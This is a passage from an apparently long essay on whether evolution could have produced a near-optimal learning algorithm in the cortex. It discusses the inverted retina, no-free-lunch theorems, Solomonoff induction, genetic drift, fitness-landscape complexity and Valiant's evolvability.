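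Two points in the same work support the view that evolution found a near-optimal learner. When a useful gene has harmful side effects, evolution usually finds other genes that counteract them, given enough time, and the cortex has had a great deal of time. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that minor neurological changes might greatly improve people's mathematics and literacy, because evolution has selected little for those skills in particular, whereas it has selected for general learning abilities. By their test, general learning should be harder to improve than mathematics or literacy.

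### The inverted retina

The vertebrate eye is the standard example of a layout that no engineer would choose. Its light-sensing cells, the photoreceptors, lie at the back of the retina and face away from the lens, so light must cross several layers of other neurons to reach them. The nerve fibres run over the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes the blind spot. Squid and octopuses also have camera eyes, but their photoreceptors face the light. According to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, the last ancestor they shared with vertebrates had no image-forming eye, so the two layouts evolved separately.

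Cisek and Hayden say that the vertebrate arrangement is not adaptive and results from the way the embryo grows. In our distant ancestors, light-sensitive cells sat on the outer surface of a flat sheet of nervous tissue and pointed outwards. The sheet later evolved to roll up into a tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, which left the cells pointing into the tube's central canal. This did no harm at first, because the animals were almost transparent and used light only to set their daily rhythms and to flee from passing shadows. Later, parts of the tube bulged sideways and became eyes. By then, many later steps of development depended on the cells' orientation, and a mutation that flipped them would have wrecked the rest of the visual wiring. It was easier to keep the layers in front of them transparent. Squid and octopuses do not form a neural tube in this way.

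The details of this history are still in dispute. The New York Times (2026) reports a proposal by Dan-Eric Nilsson, Tom Baden and colleagues that both of our eyes derive from one light-sensitive patch on top of an ancestor's head some 560 million years ago. *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* argues for such an origin on the grounds that the retina's cells belong to two ancient lineages of photoreceptor. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist outside the project, told the newspaper that "the jury is still out". Oomens (2024), in *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling*, explores the possibility that the inversion was an unavoidable result of how the eye took shape. If so, the inversion was a by-product of growth rather than an accident or a result of selection for sharper sight.

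In the backwards retina, tissue in front of the photoreceptors scatters some light, which blurs and dims the image. The tapetum, the reflective layer that makes a cat's eyes shine at night, has evolved dozens of times in vertebrates. The Human Evolution Blog's *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina* (2023) presents it as compensation for this layout. The evidence for that is suggestive at best, since a second pass of light through the photoreceptors would help an animal see in the dark whichever way those cells faced.

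Defenders of the vertebrate eye reply that its layout has advantages. Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009), in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*, argue that it saves space, especially in small eyes, by putting the retina's neurons inside the eye. By a rough calculation, a retina 0.2 millimetres thick that lines half of a spherical eye fills about a quarter of the eye's volume if the radius is 1 millimetre, but only 2.5 per cent if the radius is 12 millimetres, roughly that of a human eye. Housing this tissue elsewhere would therefore take a lot of extra room for a small fish, relative to the size of its eye, but very little for a person. Kröger and Biehlmaier concede that the octopus layout may be better for large eyes, though it has problems too.

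Baden and Nilsson (2022) go further and argue that the retina's inversion brought benefits that vertebrates might never have exploited had their retinas started the other way round. One possible benefit is early processing. The vertebrate retina compresses the image before sending it down a slim optic nerve, whereas the photoreceptors of squid and octopuses send their fibres straight to large optic lobes behind the eye.

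Later adjustments have also removed much of the disadvantage. Long cells called Müller cells carry light past the scattering tissue like optical fibres, and at the centre of the human retina, where sight is sharpest, the overlying layers are pushed aside. In *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, Cannell quotes a passage that calls the performance of vertebrate eyes "close to perfect". The physics of light typically limits how sharply they see, and birds of prey have the most acute vision of any animal.

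Cannell's opponent in that discussion did not dispute that people see well, but asked why the processing neurons could not sit behind the photoreceptors, which would give a large eye both a clear path for light and plenty of computation. Cannell replied that this would have no ultimate advantage. The opponent also suggested that if the octopus eye is inferior to ours, then evolution failed there instead. Cannell answered that both layouts might be close to optimal once evolution had tuned them.

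That answer may well be correct, but it shifts the claim from the eye's layout to its tuning. Selection seems to be very good at fine-tuning a layout it has inherited. In 1994, according to the New York Times, Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a patch of light-sensitive cells could take the shape of an image-forming eye in a few hundred thousand years. Yet no known vertebrate has reversed its retina in roughly half a billion years. So an eye can perform almost as well as physics allows without having the best possible layout.

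In the cortex, the number of cells, how fast synapses change and the balance between areas look like tuning, while the reliance on local signals may be part of the layout. Evidence that neurons waste little energy, or that people see nearly as well as their eyes permit, is mainly about the tuning.

### Anatomy and learning

The giraffe's laryngeal nerve is an even worse design. It runs from the brain down into the chest, loops round an artery near the heart, and climbs back up to the voice box, a detour of several metres. The path was short in our fish-like ancestors, and the nerve stretched as necks grew longer.

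A defender of the universal learning view can object that this kind of failure need not carry over to the cortex. A nerve cannot shorten its own path, but a learning system can change its own connections to work around a bad starting point. Something similar happened in the ferrets whose hearing cortex came to process vision.

The objection applies well to learned circuits, but experience leaves the learning algorithm largely unchanged. A child who practises the violin changes many synapses, while the chemistry that governs those changes stays much the same. Experience can alter how readily synapses change, and people can learn better ways to study, but neither replaces the basic rule. Pitkow, in the interview with Middlebrooks, groups local learning with the body's two-sided symmetry as inherited features that are not necessarily optimal, so local learning may be a handicap that practice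 cannot remove.

Learning could even help preserve a poor inherited design by greatly weakening selection for a repair. Suppose a flaw in the brain's layout would reduce an animal's number of offspring by 10 per cent without learning, but learning makes up nine-tenths of the loss. A mutation that repaired the flaw would then raise fitness by about 1 per cent instead of about 11 per cent.

The brain, however, may have had a way to change that the giraffe's nerve lacked. Jacob describes how, when a gene is accidentally duplicated, one copy can change while the other keeps its original function. Cisek and Hayden count duplication followed by specialisation among the few kinds of change that tend to succeed. A spare copy of a gene for some synaptic protein, active in only one region, could have tested a new learning rule there without disturbing the rest of the brain. If such trials had often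 succeeded, different areas of the cortex should now learn by different rules. If all areas use the same rule, that rule may be hard to improve on, or alternatives may seldom have arisen.

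## Whether a best method of general inference exists

The cortex's learning algorithm can be near-optimal only if an optimal one exists. The no-free-lunch theorems, a well-known group of results in computer science, show that no algorithm is best when performance is averaged over a range of problems that no animal faces, so they don't rule out a best algorithm for the problems animals do face.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

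Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the outcomes of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. A learning algorithm must make one of two guesses for each of the seven possible records of earlier mornings, including the empty record on the first morning, so there are 128 possible algorithms. Every algorithm, sensible or not, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, each is wrong exactly half the time.

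The general result for two labels works the same way. A learner sees the correct labels for some of a finite set of inputs and guesses the rest, and only errors on those guesses count. If every possible labelling of the inputs gets equal weight, every learning algorithm has an average error of one half.

Researchers often choose between algorithms by testing each on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concludes from these theorems, the first of which he published in the 1990s, that keeping the algorithm that does worst would work equally well on average over all possible problems.

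The result depends on the equal weighting. If all eight breakfast histories are equally likely, the chance of oatmeal each morning is one half, regardless of what was eaten on earlier mornings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore describe the uniform average as, in effect, an assumption that learning is impossible.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, show that the real world is very unlike this. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. Almost all random strings are incompressible, and at most one in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Yet the researchers greatly compressed the labels in most of the real datasets they tried, including images and tables.

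They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. Networks designed for images still generalised well on tables rearranged as pictures. Even untrained language models, with random connections, produced simple sequences far more often than would be expected by chance. The group concludes that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems.

This answers the pessimistic reading of the theorems, but it does not identify a best learner. Wolpert does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed, but he points out that their non-uniformity alone is no reason to choose one algorithm over another. The choice depends on how well an algorithm's assumptions fit the problems it will be used on. Very many algorithms are biased toward simple patterns, but they can still differ greatly in which patterns they treat as simple and how quickly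 they learn them.

*From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) reasonably infers from the theorems that the brain can be efficient only on a certain class of problems, and looks to the brain for assumptions specific enough to make learning fast but general enough to be widely useful. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) goes further and argues that engineers should build specialised modules because no single inductive bias suits every problem. Modules may well help, but a set of modules, together with a rule for choosing between them, is itself a learning algorithm, and averaged over all possible problems it too is wrong half the time. The theorems therefore do not favour the evolved modularity view over the universal learning view.

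### Prediction from a list of hypotheses

"Best" has a more definite meaning once someone specifies the hypotheses a learner should consider. A Bayesian predictor gives each hypothesis a weight and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

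A common scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty of log2(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is one bit for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and zero for a probability of 1.

A Bayesian predictor that starts with N equally weighted hypotheses gives a whole sequence of events the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it. This average is at least 1/N of the best hypothesis's probability, so the predictor's total log loss (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives the sequence) is at most log2 N bits higher than the best hypothesis's. With 1,024 hypotheses, the difference is at most 10 bits. For example, if the best hypothesis gives a hundred-day weather record a probability of 2^(−60), the predictor gives it at least 2^(−70), so the predictor's loss is at most 70 bits, compared with 60 for the hypothesis.

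The 10 bits limit the predictor's total extra loss over the entire sequence, however long it is. If the best hypothesis has a total loss of 600,000 bits after a million days, the predictor's loss is at most 600,010 bits. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general version, in which the limit for a hypothesis with starting weight *w* is log2(1/*w*) instead of log2 N. The bound holds for every sequence, even if all the hypotheses are false, but the best of them may then predict poorly, and the predictor is only guaranteed to do nearly as well.

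For some lists, no method can guarantee a lower loss. Suppose each of the 1,024 hypotheses predicts, with certainty, a different ten-day sequence of wet and dry days. Any predictor's probabilities for the 1,024 sequences add up to one, so it gives at least one of them a probability of 1/1,024 or less. If that sequence occurs, the predictor's loss is at least 10 bits, while the correct hypothesis has a loss of zero. Equal weights therefore minimize the worst-case loss. Someone who knows that wet days tend to follow wet days can do better on average with unequal weights. The optimal predictor depends on the list and the weights, which together make up its inductive bias.

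The bound also shows that considering more hypotheses need not require much more data. Going from about a thousand hypotheses to about a million adds only 10 bits to the bound. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar calculation for choosing among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples. With 99 per cent confidence, the chosen model's error rate on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate. This favours the universal learning view, because a learner can consider a very wide range of hypotheses without vast experience. But the computation grows much faster than the data, because a predictor that follows a million hypotheses separately has to compute a million forecasts at every step.

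### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, that the list include every hypothesis a computer program can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says this covers essentially any conceivable natural environment. Shorter programs get more weight. In a suitable code, a hypothesis whose program is L bits long has a weight of about 2^(−L), so by the same bound the predictor's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most about L bits. If a 1,000-bit program describes the environment perfectly, the predictor loses at most about 1,000 bits over an unlimited future.

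No computer can carry out this method. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that some program can produce. A second program could run the first, find which of two symbols it predicts is more likely to come next, and print the other. The second program's output would be a computable sequence that the first never learns to predict. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a general logic of induction. The argument also applies to a brain if a computer could in principle simulate that brain.

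A computer could run ever more of the candidate programs for ever longer, and its estimates would approach Solomonoff's probabilities. But some programs run forever without producing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all, so the user would never know how far the current estimates were from those probabilities.

Solomonoff induction is also a poor standard for judging the cortex, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose that translating any program between two languages adds at most 500 bits. A hypothesis's shortest programs in the two languages then differ in length by at most 500 bits, which is trivial compared with a lifetime's data. But that difference can change the hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^500, which could easily decide what a child concludes from three examples of a new word.

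Sterkenburg adds that any working prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction if one chooses the language and the limits on computation to suit it. In this sense, the cortex would approximate Solomonoff induction even if it learned badly.

### Short programs and powerful predictors

No computable predictor can learn every sequence, and Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that no short program can learn even all the reasonably simple ones. A predictor that can learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of roughly *n* or more.

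The proof uses the same contrary program. If a predictor is 10,000 bits long and the instructions for running it and reversing its guesses take another 100, then a program of 10,100 bits produces a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. A predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to 20,000 bits must be longer than 10,000 bits. More data does not help, because Legg already allows the predictor unlimited data, time and memory.

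The theorem is weaker evidence than it seems against Cannell's idea that a simple learning algorithm could be close to the best, because the sequences it relies on are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg also shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* symbols some program can produce in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all large enough *n*. By the fiftieth symbol, that allows about 10^15 steps. An animal probably never needs to predict anything outside this range, so the theorem does not rule out a short learning algorithm that could eventually learn everything the animal needs.

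The difficulty is how long "eventually" can take. To make a prediction after *n* symbols, this short predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each. After 50 symbols, that comes to about 5 × 10^30 steps, which would take a machine running 10^18 steps a second about 160,000 years. A short program can be extremely general if speed does not matter, but an animal needs its predictions quickly.

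### Why learners with limited computation differ

Even a modest set of hypotheses can require too much computation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, such as diseases and symptoms, with probabilities attached and arrows showing which facts directly influence which. If a patient could have any combination of 40 diseases, there are about a trillion possibilities, and each further disease doubles the number.

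Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general, although some methods avoid checking every combination of values in many networks. A fast method that worked for all Bayesian networks would also quickly solve a large class of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing an answer within a fixed margin of error is also NP-hard.

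These results are about the worst case. Exact inference is quick when the arrows form a simple tree, for example. Two Bayesian learners that start with the same hypotheses and weights would make the same predictions, given the same data, if they had unlimited computation. When computation is limited, they have to take shortcuts, and a shortcut that works well for one kind of network may fail on another. A brain's inductive bias therefore includes its shortcuts as well as its starting assumptions.

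*Magna Alta Doctrina*, another essay by Cannell, describes a shortcut in deep networks that Cannell calls deep factoring. A network might have 20 layers of 1,000 units, with each unit combining two units from the layer below. Written out separately, the function that each top unit computes is a tree of about a million operations, so all 1,000 functions would take about a billion. The network needs only 20,000 because the functions share intermediate results.

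Cannell argues that any practical system with general intelligence will have to share work this way, and doing so certainly saves a lot of work. But the network can consider only functions built from shared parts, and Cannell acknowledges that these are a somewhat biased sample of all possible programs. If the brain does something similar, that would explain how it can search so many possibilities, but it would not show that the brain shares the right parts or adjusts them in the best way.

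### The argument from asymptotic class

*Brain Efficiency* claims that brains and deep networks are both "already in the optimal broad asymptotic complexity class". An asymptotic class describes how a learner's needs grow as a problem gets larger, ignoring constant factors. A learner that needs two examples for every feature of a problem is in the same class as one that needs 2,000, because both need twice as many examples when the number of features doubles.

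Cannell reaches this conclusion by assuming that successful models are spread evenly among the possible ones, which nearly settles the matter in advance. If they were, no learner could gain by testing some kinds of model first, and only the number of models tested would matter. The assumption resembles the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorems. In a world with structure, a good learner does better largely by trying the right kinds of model early.

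Even if Cannell is right about the class, learners within it can differ greatly in how much data they need. Suppose one exact Bayesian learner starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses and another with 2^10,000, and both sets include the correct one. If each yes-or-no observation eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, the first learner needs 10 observations and the second needs 10,000. They are still in the same class, because for both the number of observations grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

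A gap of the same size could arise if both learners started with the same 1,024 hypotheses but the second extracted only a thousandth of a bit from each observation. It would again need about 10,000 observations, this time because it used evidence less effectively. Counting observations alone therefore can't show whether a learner's advantage comes from better starting assumptions, which an animal might inherit, or from a better way of using evidence.

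Cannell's own figures include a gap this large. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that language models of the GPT-3 generation would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. Cannell attributes much of the difference to experience, since people see and handle the things that words refer to and choose what to read. That may be right, but if brains and language models are in the same class, one member of that class can still need thousands of times more text than another. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* likewise concedes that although all such machines are equally general in theory, in practice "quantitative distinctions do matter".

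### A definition that can be tested

Legg suggests that a more realistic theory of prediction should restrict both the problems and the predictors, and perhaps also consider how quickly a predictor learns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly argue that one can justify a learning algorithm relative to stated assumptions by showing that it does as well as possible under them. Together these ideas suggest that we can define the optimal learner as the one with the best average performance on a stated range of problems, within stated limits on data, time and energy.

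We have to specify how often each kind of problem in the range occurs, because which learner is better overall can depend on the mix. Suppose learner A scores 90 on images and 60 on grammar, while learner B scores 70 and 80 with the same resources. If 80 per cent of the problems are images, A averages 84 and B averages 72. If only 20 per cent are images, A averages 66 and B averages 78.

Under this definition, a best learner exists whenever the limits allow only finitely many designs, as a limit on program length does, though several designs may tie. Finding a best design, or proving that a given design is one, may still be impossible in practice. A claim of near-optimality should therefore also state a margin, such as needing at most twice as much data as the best possible learner.

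Cannell's claim about the cortex meets part of this standard because it includes limits on power, size and experience and covers only tasks that mattered to animals. Cannell does not specify how often each kind of problem occurs or how much of the cortex's starting bias a rival learner may also have. If an engineer changes any of these conditions, for instance by allowing a megawatt of power or by requiring the learner to produce proofs rather than escape predators, a different learner may be best, even if the cortex is the best possible under Cannell's conditions.

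## How well natural selection can search for a learning algorithm

Even if there is a best learning algorithm within an animal's limits, natural selection had to find it, and selection gets very little information from each trial. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an online essay, compares this search to running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After millions of decisions, the owner gets one yes-or-no answer and cannot tell which decisions mattered. The essay describes evolution as a slow outer process that trains a fast inner one, such as an animal's learning during its life. A better learning algorithm spreads only if it increases the number of offspring enough to stand out from the other things that affect that number.

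### Mutation, selection and drift

Mutation produces new versions of genes, whether or not they help. Selection makes the helpful versions more common. Genetic drift is random change in how common each version is. For example, a mouse with better synapses may still be killed by an owl before it breeds. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

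Drift limits how finely selection can perfect a trait, and biologists call this limit the drift barrier. A population of N animals carries 2N copies of each gene, because each animal inherits one from each parent. If a new mutation has no effect on fitness, each of the 2N copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of every copy in the distant future. The mutation therefore takes over the population with probability 1/(2N). If each copy changes fitness by a fraction *s*, a formula that Motoo Kimura published in 1962 gives the probability as about

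(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4N*s*)).

For a harmful mutation, *s* is negative. An improvement is about e^(4N*s*) times as likely to spread through the whole population as the mutation that undoes it. When *s* is far below 1/(2N), this ratio is close to 1, and selection hardly favours the improvement. The ratio is about 7 when *s* is 1/(2N), and about 500 million when *s* is ten times larger.

N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of animals alive. A common long-run estimate for humans is N = 10,000, which puts the barrier at 0.005 per cent and gives a mutation with no effect a 1 in 20,000 chance of spreading to the whole population.

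| Gain in fitness | Chance that the improvement takes over | Chance that the reverse mutation takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005% | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.005% | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 64,000 |
| 0.05% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 billion |

Harmful mutations are usually much more common than helpful ones, so selection starts to lose ground somewhere around the middle row.

Drift is a weak limit if a single mutation brings a large gain. Suppose a mutation halved the experience an animal needed to learn and so gave it 2 per cent more offspring. That gain is 400 times the drift barrier, so drift would not explain why animals lack such a mutation. But suppose the same 2 per cent were spread over 2,000 genes, each worth 0.001 per cent. In the long run, about 60 per cent of those genes would have the better version if mutations in both directions were equally common, and only about 13 per cent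 would if harmful mutations were ten times as common as helpful ones. Drift can therefore keep a learning algorithm well short of its best form if its quality depends on very many genes with tiny effects.

### Crossing valleys

In the earlier two-gene example, either change alone lowers fitness by 10 per cent and both together raise it by 20 per cent. A population can cross this valley without most of its members ever having the worse design. Suppose there are 20,000 animals with, for simplicity, one copy of each gene, and each gene mutates to its new version once in 100,000 births. A new single mutant then appears about every two or three generations. On average, its family shrinks by a tenth each generation and has ten members in total before it dies out. Each member has a one-in-100,000 chance of gaining the second mutation, so a double mutant appears about once in 25,000 generations.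 About three in ten double mutants found a line that doesn't die out by chance while it is still rare, so the average crossing takes around 80,000 generations. For animals with one generation a year, that is 80,000 years, which is not long in evolutionary terms.

The crossing time depends heavily on how many different mutations would work. If only a change to one particular letter of DNA in each gene will do, the mutation rate is closer to one in 100 million, and the crossing takes about 80 billion generations. The number of genes also matters. If three had to change, and every intermediate reduced fitness by 10 per cent, crossing would take about 270 million generations at the original mutation rate. The valley's depth matters less, because even if each single change halved the animal's fitness, crossing the two-gene valley would take only about five times as long.

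Small populations can also cross a valley of low fitness by random drift. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, a review, describes the geneticist Sewall Wright's picture of evolution as a landscape in which height stands for fitness and populations can get stuck on low peaks. Wright thought they needed more than selection to escape, and according to *How to Break Through the Ceiling of Scientific Progress*, an essay that borrows the idea, he relied on drift in small populations and migration between them. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by 10 per cent takes over a population of ten about once in 240 cases, and a population of 100 about once in 10^18. But the drift barrier for a population of ten is 5 per cent, so such a group is also likely to lose most of its small improvements. A species made up of many small groups can partly avoid this problem, because migrants from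 a group that has crossed the valley can carry the better design to the rest.

A population can also go around the valley. *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* describes neutral networks, sets of genotypes linked by mutation and equal in fitness. A population can drift through such a network without losing fitness, and each new genotype puts different mutations within reach. In the two-gene example, a change in a third gene might have no effect by itself but make the first change harmless. Population size does not affect how fast neutral changes accumulate. A population of N individuals produces 2N*u* neutral mutations per generation at a given gene, where *u* is the mutation rate per copy. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to the whole population, so neutral mutations become universal at a rate of *u* per generation.

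Genomes have thousands of genes, so a learning algorithm that seems impossible to improve when biologists consider only two of them may be improvable through changes to others. However, *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* uses mathematical models of complex fitness landscapes to argue that evolution will probably end at a local peak, where no small genetic change increases fitness. These models contain many local peaks, but even more points where some small change would increase fitness.

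### Climbs that take too long

An old learning algorithm is probably near a local optimum only if selection can reach one in the time available. In *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev challenges the assumption that selection can do this. On some fitness landscapes, which Kaznatcheev calls hard, selection would need an infeasible number of steps to reach even the nearest local optimum.

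If each of *n* genes has a better version regardless of the others, a population needs at most *n* improvements to reach the peak. When genes interact, an improvement in one can make it worth reversing an earlier change in another, and this can happen many times. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) cites a classic fitness landscape with a route that rises at every step and still visits all 2^*n* combinations, which for 60 genes takes about 10^18 steps. If the interactions form a tree, with no loops, no climb takes more than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or 1,830 for 60 genes. The paper's own result is that quite sparse networks with loops can make every upward route from certain starting points exponentially long.

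This can happen even without valleys. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) describes landscapes with a single peak and no pair of genes like the one in the two-gene example. From every starting point, some upward route reaches the peak in fewer than *n* steps. But a population that takes improvements as they happen to arise can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of *n*.

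Kaznatcheev also proves a limit that applies to every possible evolutionary process, including those with sex, drift or large mutations. The proof uses the NK model, in which each of N genes contributes an amount to fitness that depends on its own version and those of K others. When K is 2 or more, no process can quickly find a local peak on every such fitness landscape, assuming, as most computer scientists believe, that a certain class of search problems has no fast general solution.

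The theorems also assume that the landscape stays fixed, and they concern the worst landscapes and, in some cases, the worst starting points. They show that evolution isn't guaranteed to reach a local peak quickly, but near-optimal designs are still possible. Nobody has mapped the landscape for learning algorithms, so we don't know whether it is easy or hard, though Kaznatcheev lists complex organisms with costly learning among the candidates for hard landscapes. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) also concludes that adaptation takes exponential time on many landscapes, even when selection favours changes towards the target over a broad region.

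Kaznatcheev finds that on hard landscapes the advantage of nearby mutants cannot shrink exponentially and must follow a power law. It is therefore risky to conclude that a population is near its peak because the next mutation would add little. Suppose the advantage starts at 10 per cent and halves every ten steps. After 110 steps it reaches the drift barrier for N = 10,000, and all later steps together add less than 0.1 per cent to fitness. Now suppose the advantage at step *t* is 1/*t*. It reaches the same barrier after 20,000 steps, but the next 20,000 would together double fitness. A biologist who tested single mutations on a cortex in the second situation would think it was finished, even though further mutations could lead to a much better design.

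### What selection can build

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks which mechanisms selection can produce within realistic times and populations. He treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. An organism faces *n* conditions, each present or absent, and for every combination one of two responses is best. The ideal function gives the best response to each combination. The organism scores +1 when its response matches the ideal and −1 when it does not, and its performance is the average score, weighted by how often each combination occurs. An organism that responds correctly 80 per cent of the time has a performance of 0.6.

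In each generation, selection compares a moderate number of mutants by overall performance, without information about which situations each one got wrong. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if, for any function in the class and from any starting point, this process reliably gets as close to perfect performance as required. The population size and number of generations may grow as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^2, and of the accuracy required, but not exponentially.

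A rule such as "respond when conditions 1 and 4 are both present" belongs to a class that is evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Mutations can add, remove or swap a condition, and Valiant proves that enough of these mutations are measurable improvements for the population to reach the target.

Parity rules, by contrast, give selection no gradient to follow if all combinations of conditions are equally common. A parity rule responds when an odd number of the conditions in some set are present, and with 50 conditions there are about 10^15 possible sets. Under that distribution, any two different parity rules agree exactly half the time, so a guess with 24 of 25 conditions right has a performance of zero, the same as a guess with none right. But a learner that can examine individual cases can find the set by solving simultaneous equations, usually from little more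 than 50 cases.

Selection might therefore produce an animal that learns things selection could never build in. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) states that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner could acquire it using only information about how well its guesses correlate with the right answers. A nervous system that compares individual experiences is not limited to that information. This is an argument for the universal learning view, because it explains why selection might favour learning over innate knowledge for some problems.

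Valiant's negative results rule out a process that reliably reaches every target in a given class within a single stage, but they do not show that any particular design is unreachable. Valiant also describes evolution in many stages, each with its own target, in which later mechanisms use the outputs of earlier ones. Such a series can build circuits of any complexity, as long as each layer is useful when it appears. A sophisticated learning algorithm could therefore evolve through a suitable series of simpler learners, but it is unknown whether such a series exists for the best learning algorithms.

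### Evolving a general or a specialised mind

A general method of choosing actions may take too long for the brain to run. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that supposing evolution supplied faster, specialised methods only moves the difficulty to evolution, which would have to find them. They examine three theories. Massive modularity, a strong form of the evolved modularity view, holds that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. The adaptive toolbox theory holds that people make decisions using a collection of simple rules of thumb. Resource rationality holds that people make the best use of limited computation.

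Rich and colleagues then define the problem that evolution would have to solve. The input is a set of situations, the animal's perception of each, the available actions, and a score for how good each action is in each situation. The output is a mind of the required type whose actions reach a given average score. For massive modularity, each module may use only a small part of what the animal perceives, and the number of modules may be at most about a third of the number of situations, so that the mind is not just a list of answers. They prove that the problem is NP-hard for all three theories, even if the required average score is low, as long as it is above zero.

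By contrast, they prove that a classically rational mind, which picks the action with the highest expected value, is tractable to evolve. One short program can check every option in any environment, but it is usually far too slow to run. With ten choices at each of 20 steps, it would have to compare 10^20 plans. The brain needs a learning algorithm that is both easy for evolution to find and fast to run, and this proof covers only the first requirement.

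Even that may overstate the result, because the proof shows only that supplying a known program of fixed length takes little computation. It does not show that mutations would produce the program through a series of useful steps. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that the program could have been impossible to evolve for other reasons.

Rich and colleagues' negative results also concern the worst case. If a standard assumption of computer science holds, no efficient process can produce a suitable modular mind for every possible environment. But our ancestors lived in particular environments, where good modules might have been easy to find. Rich and colleagues themselves suggest that the world may be "friendly" in this way. So the theorem doesn't rule out a near-optimal modular mind, just as Valiant's results don't rule out a near-optimal learner. It does remove the common argument that evolution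 must have produced modules because general reasoning is intractable. Rich and colleagues think evolution probably did only part of the design work, with the brain configuring its own strategies.

### The genomic bottleneck

Selection acts on a brain through its genes. The human genome holds 6 billion bits, or about 0.8 gigabytes, and Cannell's calculation showed that this is far too few to list the brain's connections. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* puts the genome at roughly 700 megabytes. Recording the strengths of 10^14 synapses alone, at four bits each, would take 50 terabytes, more than 60,000 times the genome's capacity.

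The neuroscientist Anthony Zador discussed this mismatch in 2019 and called it a genomic bottleneck. Genes must instead encode compact rules, which may be rules for learning but may also be rules of growth that produce innate skills. In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues compressed the connections of several artificial networks by orders of magnitude. Without further training, the networks rebuilt from the compressed versions could perform nearly as well as the fully trained originals. The bottleneck is therefore compatible with many innate skills.

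It also makes a compact learning algorithm a more plausible target for selection than a detailed wiring plan. Valiant (2014), in *What must a global theory of cortex explain*, points out that a theory places "a much lighter burden on evolution" if randomly connected neurons can compute something useful with simple local rules. In Valiant's model, such networks can form new memories and associate existing ones by changing only existing synapses. An early animal could thus have benefited from a crude learning rule before it had much specialised wiring, which provides the useful first stage that Valiant's account of evolution requires.

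Selection might also protect a compact algorithm from drift more easily. If ten genes determine most of the algorithm's quality, each probably affects fitness much more than it would if 2,000 genes did. But a compact algorithm may still be hard to reach. Even if two learning rules each take only a few genes to specify, evolving from one to the other may require intermediates with much lower fitness or an extremely long series of improvements.

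### Evolving networks that learn

Selection can also make an animal learn faster without changing its learning algorithm. Midler and Vazquez (2026) tested this with artificial neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a preprint reviewed by eLife. Each network started with inherited connection strengths and was trained briefly by gradient descent. The networks that performed best after training became parents. Their offspring inherited the parents' connection strengths from before training, with small random changes, so nothing a parent had learned passed directly to the next generation.

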